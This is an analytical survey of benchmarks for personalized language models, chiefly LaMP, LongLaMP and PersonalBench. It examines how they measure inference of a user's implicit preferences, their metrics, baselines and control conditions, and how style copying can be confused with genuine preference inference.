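# Benchmarks that test whether language models infer a user's preferences from past interactions

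## What it means to infer one person's preferences, and how a benchmark tests it

Benchmarks for preference inference test whether a language model can work out what a particular person wants from their past behaviour. The record of that behaviour, called the interaction history, may include texts the person wrote, products they rated or bought, or earlier conversations with a chatbot. The model then gets a new request that doesn't state the user's preferences. Its output should suit this user's unstated, or implicit, preferences rather than those of users in general.

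The problem now matters in practice because widely used assistants keep such records. Kumari reported in *AI memory explained* (July 2026) that ChatGPT carries useful details from one conversation into later ones, and that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, photos, search history and YouTube if the user permits it.

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who asks for help polishing an email may reveal their dining habits in it. Suppose the email thanks a colleague for dinner, apologises for leaving early because the music made it impossible to talk, and says the tiny noodle counter afterwards was the best part of the night. The signature shows that the sender promotes events for a nightclub. The model fixes the grammar, and three weeks later the same user asks where to take a sister for dinner on Saturday.

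A generic answer lists the best-reviewed restaurants in town and would be the same for anybody. An answer based on a stereotype relies on the signature. It assumes that people who work in nightclubs like a lively room, so it suggests a new place with a DJ. Researchers call an expectation about what a group of people usually likes a population prior. Such priors are often right, but this one is wrong. The inferred answer uses what this person did and how they felt about it to suggest somewhere small and quiet. That suggestion could still be wrong, because one email is thin evidence and perhaps the noise only mattered because there was something to discuss that evening.

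### The four parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark of this kind needs a history, a new request, a ground truth (whatever its designers treat as the correct answer about this user's preference) and a score. The model's task is

output = model(request, history of user *u*)

and the benchmark then computes

score = metric(output, ground truth for user *u*).

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark in this line, defines the history as a set of pairs, each holding a past input and the output the user produced or approved for it. For a journalist, the pairs are articles and their headlines. The new request is then another article, and the ground truth, which is hidden from the model, is the headline the journalist gave it.

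The user profile is the history in the form a benchmark stores it. Some benchmarks store the raw items, and others store a written summary of the user, which means that whoever wrote the summary has already done part of the inferring. Raw histories can be very long, so many systems first search the profile for a few items that resemble the request and show the model only those. A search for "dinner on Saturday" would probably find the email about the noodle counter but miss an email complaining about a loud office party, which is just as informative. A low score can therefore mean that the model was never shown the evidence.

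### Writing as the user and writing for the user

In some benchmarks the model writes as the user, for instance by drafting the subject line of their email, while in others it writes for the user, for instance by answering their question. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a benchmark built from questions on the forum network Stack Exchange, treats these as fundamentally different problems. They differ in the evidence the model has. Someone's last fifty subject lines are examples of what the model has to produce, so it can do well by continuing the pattern.

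The same fifty lines are only indirect evidence of what that person wants to read. People who write curt emails may want long, patient explanations of their tax return. A model that answers them curtly is style copying, which means reproducing the wording, tone or format of the history without working out what the user wants. Copying style and inferring preferences can overlap, since a journalist's choice of what to put in a headline reflects judgement as well as habit. But a good score for drafting someone's emails is weak evidence that the model would answer that person's questions well.

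### Inferring, recalling and asking

A model infers a preference when it uses evidence about a person to work out what they want in a new situation, without the person having stated that preference. In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a user tells a chatbot "I don't like jazz" and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. To answer well, the model has to recall the statement and notice that it rules out many of the usual recommendations for visitors. It does not have to infer the dislike, because the user stated it.

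Zhao and colleagues distinguish the ability to infer a preference from the abilities to find it again in a long conversation, to follow it once known, and to do all this without a reminder. A single wrong answer does not show which of these failed. *HorizonBench* (2026) offers a way to separate recall from inference. It generates conversations, then rewrites only the user's messages that express a preference and the assistant's next reply. In one version the user states the preference plainly, and in the other only tangential remarks and context hint at it. Everything else, including the test items, stays the same, so a fall in score from the first version to the second comes from the way the user expressed the preference. However, if a careful human reader could not work out the preference from the hints either, the fall measures missing information rather than poor inference.

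An assistant could also ask the user directly. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated user, played by a language model. In one dialogue, the simulated user wants restaurants in Mumbai and avoids spicy food, which the assistant isn't told. GPT-4o-mini starts with broad questions and asks about dietary restrictions in its third. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, asks about regional cuisines and doesn't reach dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Because the simulated user answers truthfully, the test measures how well a model chooses questions, and there is little left to infer once it asks the right one. A real assistant would both ask and infer, and asking is often more sensible, but a benchmark that allows questions doesn't show what the model could learn from the history alone.

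### Why the right answer is hard to get

Only the person whose preferences are being inferred knows the right answers to questions about them. In *LaMP-QA*, Salemi and Zamani call the original asker the most reliable evaluator, but add that bringing the same person back for repeated studies is impractical, costly and often impossible.

Other people are a shaky substitute. On Stack Exchange the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, while everybody else votes. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoPA*, looked for cases where the asker accepted one answer and the community gave more votes to another, and found 15,963 users who had each done this at least three times. Impatience would be an obvious explanation: the asker takes the first answer that works, and a better one arrives later. Yet in 72.7% of the cases the accepted answer was no older than the top-voted one. (This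 does not dispose of timing altogether, since older answers have had longer to collect votes.)

Users may not know what they want. Tsaknakis and colleagues describe some preferences as subconscious, and Salemi and Zamani concede that people asking questions leave things out of their own descriptions without noticing. Watching what users choose helps only partly. In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress that the response a user picks is only the best of those shown, so the user might have preferred one that wasn't.

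A person's preferences vary with context and change over time. Shen and colleagues model a preference as dependent on the user's current need, so the same person may want terse, direct replies about code and broad, chatty ones about daily life. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracks changes over months in individual users, for whom one interest fades while another grows and a third holds steady. A ground truth recorded in January may therefore be out of date by June, in which case a model that contradicts it may be correct.

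Benchmark designers can't observe a user's preferences directly, so they use a stand-in. This can be something the user wrote later, a record of what they bought, a label from another person, or the preference of a persona. A persona is a written description of an invented user, from which a language model generates conversations and preferences. Designers know exactly what an invented user wants because they decide it, but the preferences don't come from a real person.

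### Ways of scoring

When the ground truth is a label, such as a star rating, the benchmark can count correct answers or measure how far off the model was. Free text is harder to score. The oldest method compares words. ROUGE, for example, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how many words or word sequences an output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "Dinner moved to Friday", the output "Friday dinner instead" has the right day but shares only two words with it, so its ROUGE score on single words is about 0.57. The output "Dinner moved to Monday" has the wrong day but shares three words and scores 0.75. Word overlap is at least relevant when the model writes as the user, since wording is part of the target. It is a poor measure when the model answers the user, because the reference is only one of many responses the user might have accepted, as *Learning from Natural Language Feedback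 for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) notes.

Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording. The model typically sees four reasonable answers, only one of which fits the user, so guessing scores 25% on average. But the options themselves can reveal the answer. If the user dislikes noise, for example, the three wrong answers are all loud restaurants and the right one is quiet, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) regard this as unavoidable for dislikes, so in *Towards Natural Personalization* they show the model one option at a time and ask whether it suits the user.

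For open answers, recent benchmarks mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. A judge with no information about the user tends to reward general quality. Su and colleagues tested this on Stack Exchange cases in which the asker had accepted the less popular of two good answers. Without information about the asker, a judge given worked examples and explicit reasoning steps scored the two answers equally more than 55% of the time and put the accepted answer ahead in fewer than 32% of cases. With a profile of the asker, built from earlier questions and covering points such as how much complexity they can handle, the judge put the accepted answer ahead in 51% to 55% of cases, so nearly half were still wrong or tied.

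A rubric narrows the judge's task by listing what to look for. In *LaMP-QA*, the model under test sees the title of a forum post and the asker's earlier posts, but not the body of the new post, where the asker explains what they need and why. A separate language model extracts a list of needs from that hidden text, and the judge gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 for each. These marks are halved and then averaged, so an answer that earns 2, 1 and 0 on three needs scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Salemi and Zamani also tried the simpler method of showing the judge two answers and asking which was better. The judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, changed its verdict in 78% of cases when they swapped the order of the answers. With the rubric, the same judge agreed with human raters 73% of the time and gave an average score of 0.44, while a version with half a billion parameters agreed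 48% of the time and gave nearly every answer a high score, with an average of 0.94.

The scoring rubric matters as much as who applies it. Under one of the judge prompts in *PGMem* (2026), an answer earns the single available point only if the hidden fact about the user changes what the answer recommends, what it warns about or what stance it takes. An answer that merely sounds personal, such as one that opens with "given your situation" and then offers the advice anyone would get, scores 0.

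Human raters usually judge on the user's behalf, with the request and some description of the user's needs in front of them. To show that the ratings are consistent, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between two raters for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they agree on every item. If they agree on 80% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. A high kappa shows that the raters read the evidence the same way, but both may still be wrong about the user, and only a rating from the user would reveal that.

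### The no-history baseline and the other-user control

A score by itself is weak evidence that a model has inferred a user's preferences, because a strong model gives good answers even to users it knows nothing about. Two comparisons help show whether the model is using the user's history, and both change only that history. The no-history baseline is the same model's score on the same items without the history. The other-user control is its score on those items with a different user's history.

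Some benchmark designers try to ensure that a model needs the user's history to answer well. Zhao and colleagues write requests for which a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference, and Jiang and colleagues discard questions that a model can answer correctly without the conversation history.

The results for GPT-4o-mini on *LaMP-QA* show why one comparison is not enough. With the asker's own history the model scored 0.471 on average, and with a random user's history 0.374. On that evidence the right history looks very valuable. But with no history at all the model scored 0.468. Nearly the whole gap came from the harm that a stranger's history did, and the asker's own history added almost nothing. (It did help a weaker model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which rose from 0.327 to 0.400.)

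The other-user control is a stricter test when the other user is similar to the original one. A random stranger's history is mostly about other subjects, so a model can do better with the user's own history just because it is on topic. In the restaurant case, a similar user would be another nightclub promoter, who wrote in an email that the loud place was wonderful and the noodle counter a letdown. A model that relies on the job in the signature will give the same recommendation as before, while one that relies on the description of the evening should now suggest somewhere livelier.

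## LaMP: the user's own later text or label as the right answer

LaMP takes its right answers from things people have already done, such as writing a headline, tagging a film or giving a product four stars. The benchmark withholds the headline, tag or rating, and the model has to reproduce it using the rest of the person's record. This has an advantage over invented personas and outside labellers because nobody has to guess the user's answer. However, a model can predict what a person did without having inferred what that person would want it to do for them.

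The model chooses a label in three of the seven tasks that Salemi and colleagues built and writes a short text in the other four.

| Task | Source of the data | What the model gets | Ground truth | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | Citation Network Dataset | Title of a new paper, two candidate references | The one the author cited | Accuracy |
| Movie tags | MovieLens, The Movie Database | Description of a film, 15 possible tags | The user's tag | Accuracy, F1 |
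| Product ratings | Amazon reviews | Text of a review | The reviewer's stars, 1 to 5 | MAE, RMSE |
| Headlines | HuffPost | News article | Its headline | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Paper titles | Citation Network Dataset | Abstract | The paper's title | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Email subjects | Avocado Research Email Collection | Body of an email | Its subject line | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |
| Tweet paraphrases | Sentiment140 | A tweet as reworded by ChatGPT | The original tweet | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L |

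Accuracy is the share of right answers, and guessing would give 0.5 on the citation task. F1 combines how often the model is right when it assigns a tag with what share of that tag's films it finds. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average difference in stars between the predicted and actual ratings. RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more. ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

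In the citation task, the wrong candidate is normally a paper that a co-author cited but the author did not, so the model usually can't rule it out just because it comes from a different field. Average profile size ranges from 18 tweets per user to 287 articles per journalist.

LaMP splits the data in two ways. In the split by user, nobody in the test set appears in the training set, which tests how a model performs on new users. In the split by time, the same people appear in both sets, and each person's most recent items are used for testing while older ones form the profile. Only the split by time guarantees that the right answer comes later than the history. In the split by user, Salemi and colleagues picked test items without regard to date, so a profile can contain things the person wrote after the test item, which a real assistant would not have.

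### One headline, from profile to score

One test item is a HuffPost article whose real headline is "The Best Cheap Wine: Two Buck Chuck vs Three Wishes". The profile holds the journalist's other articles, each with its headline. A search program ranks these articles by their similarity to the text of the wine article. Salemi and colleagues tried two such programs. BM25 scores articles by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, while Contriever is a neural network that compares meaning. They also tried choosing the most recent articles and choosing articles at random.

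Suppose the search finds an old piece called "The Best Cheap Coffee: Diner vs Drive-Through" (an invented example). The program puts it into a fixed template, followed by the new request:

"The Best Cheap Coffee: Diner vs Drive-Through" is the title for "[text of the coffee article]". Generate a headline for the following article: [text of the wine article]

The main experiments in 2023 used FlanT5-base, a language model with 250 million parameters. Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned it on each task with an input limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They reserved 256 tokens for the request, which left 64 for each article if four were retrieved. When an item was too long, they cut text from the article and kept the headline.

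The model's output then goes to the metric, where

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the real headline)

A model without history might write "Comparing Two Buck Chuck and Three Wishes Wines", which shares five words with the real headline and scores 10/18, or 0.56. A model that had learned the journalist's pattern might write "The Best Cheap Wine: Charles Shaw vs Whole Foods", which also shares five words but scores only 10/19, or 0.53, even though it is much closer to how this journalist writes headlines.

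Actual scores are far lower than either. FlanT5-base averaged 0.153 without history and 0.173 with the best-matching article. These headlines are about ten words long, so typically fewer than two words match, and the history adds roughly one more matching word for every five headlines.

### Where the gains come from

LaMP's experiments include the no-history baseline and a form of the other-user control, in which the prompt contains a random item from anybody's profile. They also include a random item from the user's own profile. These are the results for FlanT5-base under the split by user, with the better of the two search programs in the last column:

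| Task and metric | No history | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | Best-matching item, same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.688 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.536 |
| Product ratings, MAE (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.248 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 |
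| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Tweet paraphrases, ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.524 |

History appears to help most with email subjects, where the gain breaks down as follows:

0.586 − 0.379 = 0.207 = 0.094 (format) + 0.013 (person) + 0.100 (topical match)

The first part can't depend on knowing the user, because it comes from a random person's email. Presumably that email helps by showing what subject lines look like in this collection. Replacing it with a random one of the user's own adds only 0.013, or 6% of the total. Salemi and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a difference that small might not appear in a second run.

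Almost half of the gain comes from picking the email most similar to the new one. That could reflect how this person describes a given kind of business, but it could also be because emails in the same thread usually share a subject line. The filters that Salemi and colleagues describe remove short emails and people who sent very few or very many, but not other messages from the same thread. Under the split by user, the profile could even contain a later reply to the new email. In such cases the model only has to copy the subject line. It is unclear how often this happens.

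Under the split by time, the four email scores are 0.479, 0.500, 0.525 and 0.545. The total gain falls to 0.066, about a third of what it was, while the part due to the person rises slightly to 0.025. The total gain may be smaller partly because the profile contains no later replies. Another possible reason is that the model has already trained on earlier emails from the same people, which would explain why its score without history is 0.100 higher than before.

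Citation choice looks different:

0.688 − 0.518 = 0.170 = 0.021 (format) + 0.059 (person) + 0.090 (topical match)

Without history, the model did barely better than a coin toss. Adding one random paper by the author produced over a third of the gain, which makes sense because almost any of a researcher's papers is evidence about their field. How much topical matching added depended on the search program, with accuracy reaching 0.649 using BM25 and 0.688 using Contriever. For product ratings and paper titles, by contrast, the model did slightly worse with a random item from the user's history than with no history, so all of the gain came from matching.

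This breakdown has a gap. The matching item always comes from the user's own profile, so a matching item from somebody else might have done just as well. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, tested this on every task except email subjects, also with FlanT5-base. They drew a pool of items from users in general, as large as an average profile, and searched it for the best match. Compared with no history, that improved movie tags and paper titles but made the other four tasks worse. So a good topical match was not enough for citations, ratings, headlines or tweets, which counts in LaMP's favour. (A pool that small, drawn from everybody, will often contain nothing very close to the new request, so the test probably understates what other people's items could do.)

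The no-history baseline also depends heavily on the model. On movie tags, a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, scored 0.609 without any user history, while FlanT5-base scored 0.556 with four of the user's films in the prompt. On email subjects under the split by time, BART, another small language model, scored 0.532 without history, close to FlanT5-base's 0.545 with the best-matching email. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing the user may just come from giving a weak model help with the task.

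### What each task can show

Citation choice comes closest to preference inference. The model is given a profile of a researcher's own papers and has to judge which of two plausible papers that researcher would cite. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that real researchers choose from far more than two. A more serious problem is that researchers often cite themselves. The method Salemi and colleagues describe for building the dataset does not exclude self-citations, so in some items the title of the right answer is probably already in the profile.

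In the movie task, the model learns how a user labels films, which is only loosely related to which films they like. Some of the 15 tags are factual, such as "based on a book" or "true story", while others, such as "thought-provoking", are opinions. When a film fits several tags, the right answer depends on the user's tagging habits. If a user nearly always picks the same tag, a model could do well by predicting that tag every time.

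In the rating task, the full review already contains most of the answer. The model only has to convert the text into stars, and even without the user's history, FlanT5-base is off by little more than a quarter of a star on average. History can help with calibration, since two customers who both write "pretty good" may give different ratings. That is information about the user, but the model never has to predict whether they would like a product they haven't yet described. Salemi and colleagues also note that real reviews usually come with a rating.

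Writing a headline, paper title or email subject involves deciding what matters in the text as well as choosing words. Predicting that decision well would be evidence that a model had inferred more than the user's style, but ROUGE counts all shared words equally. An abstract already contains many of the words in its title, which helps explain why FlanT5-base scores 0.418 on paper titles without any information about the author. Researchers who write a series of papers on one system also tend to repeat its name, so a matching title from the profile supplies more of the right words. The ground truth may not even be the user's own choice, because co-authors agree on titles together and editors write the headlines at many news sites.

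Tweet paraphrasing is almost purely a test of style copying. ChatGPT's rewording already gives the model the content, so the model only has to recover how the user typed it. One target tweet reads "I hope so! what time do you get out? I get out at 335". Knowing what this person wants would not help a model write "335" instead of "3:35". When Salemi and colleagues tried two larger models without fine-tuning, this was the only task on which the user's history lowered the ROUGE-1 scores, from 0.453 to 0.448 for FlanT5-XXL and from 0.399 to 0.390 for GPT-3.5.

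### Which part of a past item helps

To infer how a journalist chooses headlines, a model would need to see both the input (the article) and the output (the headline) of each past item, because the choice depends on the article. Wu and colleagues tested whether models need both by pairing inputs from one set of past items with outputs from another.

For most tasks, it did not matter whether the user's past inputs in the prompt were paired with their real outputs. On paper titles, the model scored 0.421 when Wu and colleagues gave it a random abstract by the user with its real title, and 0.428 when they kept the title but replaced the abstract with one from a different paper. Choosing better outputs, such as titles, clearly raised scores, but choosing better inputs, such as abstracts, had little effect.

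They then removed the inputs. With only the user's past outputs in the prompt, the model did about as well on headlines as it did with complete items, and better on movie tags and paper titles. Removing the outputs and keeping the inputs lowered performance on every task they tried. Dropping the inputs also lets more of the user's outputs fit into the prompt, which raised F1 on movie tags from 0.571 to 0.626. Ratings were the exception, since a list of scores is of little use without the reviews.

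A list of old headlines without their articles can show a person's favourite phrases, subjects and typical length, but not how that person turns an article into a headline. Since the list was enough, the gains on the headline and title tasks probably come more from copying style and reusing familiar vocabulary than from inferring the user's judgement. Wu and colleagues also found that items near the beginning of the prompt had more influence than later ones, so the order of a person's history in the prompt can change a system's score.

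### Results with newer models

LaMP is still a standard test for personalization methods, though often with six tasks instead of seven. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) omits the email-subject task because the corpus isn't public. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it, explaining that the public files contain only identifiers and that the emails require a licence. This removes the task with the largest apparent gain and the best safeguard against contamination. Salemi and colleagues included private emails because language models might have seen the tweets, reviews, articles and papers during training.

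Ju and colleagues compared raw histories with written summaries. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately for each kind of history and tested it on validation items under the split by time:

| Task and metric | No history | Last 15 items, word for word | Summary written by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 0.532 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.565 | 0.888 | 0.880 |
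| Product ratings, MAE (lower is better) | 0.252 | 0.211 | 0.222 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.195 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.441 | 0.498 | 0.486 |
| Tweet paraphrases, ROUGE-1 | 0.511 | 0.542 | 0.526 |

The gains on the first two tasks are now very large. On citation choice, the model still does little better than chance without the user's history, but gets four in five right with it. The jump on movie tags may partly reflect people tagging films in batches and reusing their last tag.

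Ju and colleagues also trained a small model to write better summaries. Summaries from versions of this model beat the raw history on citations (0.809) and movie tags (0.899), but the raw history beat every summary on all three writing tasks. They attribute this to ROUGE rewarding overlap with the user's earlier wording, which raw history preserves and a summary loses. A summary can record that someone likes short headlines or works on recommender systems, which is enough to choose a citation, but it won't contain the exact words the person tends to use. The same summary can therefore score well when the task calls for a label and poorly when it calls for text.

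Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with 9 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. Their best method, which decides for each request how many past items to include, reached an accuracy of 0.686 (0.714) on citations and 0.539 (0.564) on movie tags, an MAE of 0.269 (0.266), and ROUGE-1 scores of 0.199 (0.177) on headlines, 0.482 (0.479) on paper titles and 0.530 (0.516) on tweets. The scores in parentheses are from the fine-tuned FlanT5-base of 2023, with retrieval tuned for each task and the same kind of split. The comparison is rough, because fine-tuning helps a great deal and Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the target from the profiles. Still, using a model 36 times larger made little difference, probably because no model or person can often guess the exact words of a headline.

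More history didn't always improve the output. When Liu and colleagues gave the model a fixed number of retrieved items, an index of quality across the six tasks rose from 96.2 with no items to 98.7 with five, then fell to 97.9 with ten. With ten items, the output was worse than with no history in 31.7% of cases.

Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter control using other users' items. They used a separate index that sets the score with the user's own items at 100. Replacing an item with one from another user, matched for subject, relevance and length, lowered the score to 99.1, and replacing the whole profile with another user's lowered it to 98.0. The index is a coarse measure, though. They also measured how much the history raised the probability the model gave to the right answer. On a logarithmic scale, the gain per token was 0.041 with the user's own items, 0.024 after the matched replacement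 and 0.005 after the full replacement. So the model uses information specific to the person, but this has very little effect on the benchmark's official scores.

Salemi and colleagues recognise that ROUGE and similar metrics take no account of the user. Human judges are an imperfect alternative. Liu and colleagues had three people compare headlines and tweets from two methods for accuracy, consistency with the user's style and overall quality. The judges agreed only moderately, with a multi-rater kappa between 0.41 and 0.47.

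### LongLaMP

*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to longer texts. The model has to complete an email from its subject and opening lines, write an abstract from a title and five keywords, write a product review from the user's rating and short summary, or expand the summary of a Reddit post into the full post. The request therefore already contains much of what the user thinks. For example, the rating shows the reviewer's verdict, and a language model extracts the keywords from the abstract that serves as the ground truth.

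The largest gains again come from emails. Under the split by time, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.183 without history, 0.173 with a random email from any user, 0.272 with a random one of the user's own and 0.299 with the best match. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the person's own emails, unlike in LaMP's subject lines. But whole emails contain greetings, stock phrases and signatures, which a model can copy from any message by the same sender. Under the split by user, the score was 0.1773 both without history and with a random email of the user's own, and 0.355 with the best match. ROUGE-L is also identical to four decimal places in the first two conditions, which suggests a mistake in the published figures. History had little effect on reviews, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.275 to 0.286.

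Kumar and colleagues add METEOR, a metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, but acknowledge that such measures don't fully capture personalization in long texts. Overlap with a single reference is less informative for longer texts. Later benchmarks therefore try to measure authorship directly, as PersonalBench does, or score the output without a reference text.

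## PersonalBench: does the output read as if the user wrote it?

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) had a language model write blog posts in the style of fifty real bloggers and measured how closely the posts resembled the bloggers' own writing. It compares the output with a person's style across many posts, whereas LaMP uses ROUGE to score how many words the output shares with one hidden text.

In every PersonalBench task, the model writes as the user, so even a perfect score would only show that it can copy the user's style. Measuring this separately is still useful for studying preference inference, because style copying is the main alternative explanation for good scores on LaMP's writing tasks.

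### How LUAR compares authors

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Older methods count punctuation marks and function words (common words such as "the" and "but"). *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, a neural network that learns its own features. It turns a set of texts by one person into a vector of 512 numbers. The similarity of two sets is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

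Rivera Soto and colleagues trained the network on comments by a million Reddit users. Each training batch held two sets of comments from each of 128 users. For a set *i* whose partner by the same user is *j*, training increased

log [ exp(s_ij / 0.01) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / 0.01) ]

where s is the cosine similarity and *k* runs over all the other sets in the batch. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.75 and its only close rival 0.73. The fraction is then e^75 / (e^75 + e^73), or 0.88. It would also be 0.88 if the similarities were 0.35 and 0.33. Training therefore rewards ranking the right author first, and the level of a score means little until somebody measures what real people score.

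LUAR works less well on unfamiliar kinds of writing, so Sawant first tested it on real blog posts. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-author pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.76 with one post on each side of a pair and 0.96 with five.

Part of that success could come from subject matter. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) points out that each person tends to write about the same topics, so a network can learn to recognise authors by topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) reports that hiding a large share of content words during training made little difference when the training set was large enough. This suggests that such networks rely mostly on style, though they may still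 use content to some extent.

### Fifty bloggers and a thousand posts

The bloggers wrote between 1999 and 2004, and each had at least 200 posts to serve as history and 50 more for testing. For five test posts per blogger, a language model summarised the subject in a sentence or two of neutral prose. Qwen 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, then wrote a short post on that subject in four ways:

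- with no history, only the summary;
- with five of the blogger's posts as examples and an instruction to match their style;
- with a style profile, which the model had written after reading up to ten posts, and no actual posts;
- with a contrast between three of the blogger's posts and three by other people, plus figures such as average sentence length.

That makes 50 × 5 × 4 = 1,000 generated posts. Sawant compared them with the blogger's real posts using LUAR, the frequencies of 60 function words, and an LLM judge. The judge, GLM-4, is from a different model family. It checked each post for five traits of the blogger's style and, separately, assessed whether the same person could have written it. The two human reference scores for function words come from *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, an April 2026 workshop paper on the same data.

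| Text | LUAR similarity | Share of traits present | Same-author verdicts | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no history | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Generated, five examples | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Generated, style profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Generated, contrast | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real, same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
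| Real, different blogger | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

On LUAR, the best method scored 0.024 higher than using no history, and each score is uncertain by about ±0.02. Matching the blogger's own level would have required a gain of 0.272. All four methods scored below 0.626, the score for a random stranger's posts, so the generated posts resembled the blogger's writing less than the stranger's posts did.

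Yet the generated posts did differ according to whom the model was imitating. Average similarity was 0.932 between posts imitating the same user and 0.858 between posts imitating different users, and LUAR separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.918. Taken together, these results suggest that the model varies its style from user to user but keeps a recognisable style of its own.

I would not put all of the 0.918 down to style, however.

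Two posts with the same target also cover the same blogger's subjects, and all four methods used the same five summaries. The natural baseline is the AUC among posts written with no history, because those posts can differ only by subject. Sawant doesn't report this baseline separately, but gives a range of 0.814 to 0.920 without explaining what the two ends refer to.

### Prompts that give away the voice

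A benchmark that asks for a new post on the same subject as a real one has to tell the model what the real post was about. The easy way is to quote its first sentence. When Sawant did this, the judge attributed 50% of the posts written with no history to the blogger, compared with 22% when the prompt used a neutral summary. The first sentence shows the blogger's vocabulary, punctuation and tone, so even the no-history baseline included a sample of the blogger's writing.

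The leak even changed which method scored higher. Adding five example posts lowered the trait score by 0.080 when the prompt included first sentences, but raised it by 0.049 when the prompt used summaries instead. LongLaMP's email task has a similar weakness, since it gives the model the opening lines of the email it has to complete.

Summaries can also omit details needed to reproduce a post. One blogger's post quoted a poem by John Henry Newman, but the summary mentioned only a poem about reverence and redemption. Working from the style profile, the model invented an anonymous poem from an old prayer book. Its input didn't identify the poem the blogger had chosen, so some of the difference between generated and real posts comes from missing information rather than poor imitation.

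### A judge that prefers the imitation

For the trait score, the judge reads ten of a blogger's posts and writes five yes-or-no questions about their style. In a separate step, it answers those questions for each generated post. The style profile does best by a wide margin, at 0.542, but the blogger's own posts score only 0.427, which suggests that the trait score does not reliably measure authorship.

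Sawant attributes this to circularity. The profile method and the judge both use a language model to pick out the striking features of a person's writing, and the generator then puts those features into every post. Real people show their habits less consistently. One blogger marked an anniversary with a list of links to old entries, while the profile-based version opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how time flies. Using a judge from another model family didn't prevent the problem, and the profile showed no advantage when measured with LUAR.

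The questions also varied between runs. Sawant had the judge extract traits three times for each of ten bloggers, and the average overlap between lists (shared traits divided by all distinct traits) was 0.22. For lists of five, that means fewer than two traits in common.

The same-author verdicts are hardly better. The judge accepted 30% of the blogger's real posts as the blogger's own, and 36% of the posts generated by the contrast method. It also accepted posts generated with no history three times as often as real posts by other bloggers, perhaps because the generated posts shared a subject with the post it compared them with.

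### Does LUAR penalise machine text?

The comparison with a stranger is fair only if LUAR treats human and machine writing alike, and there is good evidence that it doesn't. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) found that the features that distinguish human authors also distinguish people from language models, and one model from another, even when the prompt asked the model to imitate a particular review.

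In the April paper, Sawant gives three reasons to think LUAR isn't merely detecting machine text. LUAR can distinguish target authors within generated text, it rates two posts by Qwen as more similar (0.918) than a post by Qwen and one by GLM-4 (0.753), and its scores vary more between methods when GLM-4 writes the posts. These observations show that LUAR registers more than machine origin, but all three could still hold if every generated post lost 0.2 for sounding like a language model.

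Comparing generated posts with other bloggers' writing as well as the intended blogger's helps, because a penalty that lowers both scores equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Generated posts had an average similarity of 0.497 to the intended blogger and 0.459 to the wrong ones, a difference of 0.038. For real posts, the difference was 0.756 − 0.626 = 0.130. By this measure, generated posts carry about 29% of the signal that identifies a real author. That figure is a generous estimate of style copying, because 0.497 is the average of all four methods, including the one with no history, and some of the signal presumably comes from subject matter.

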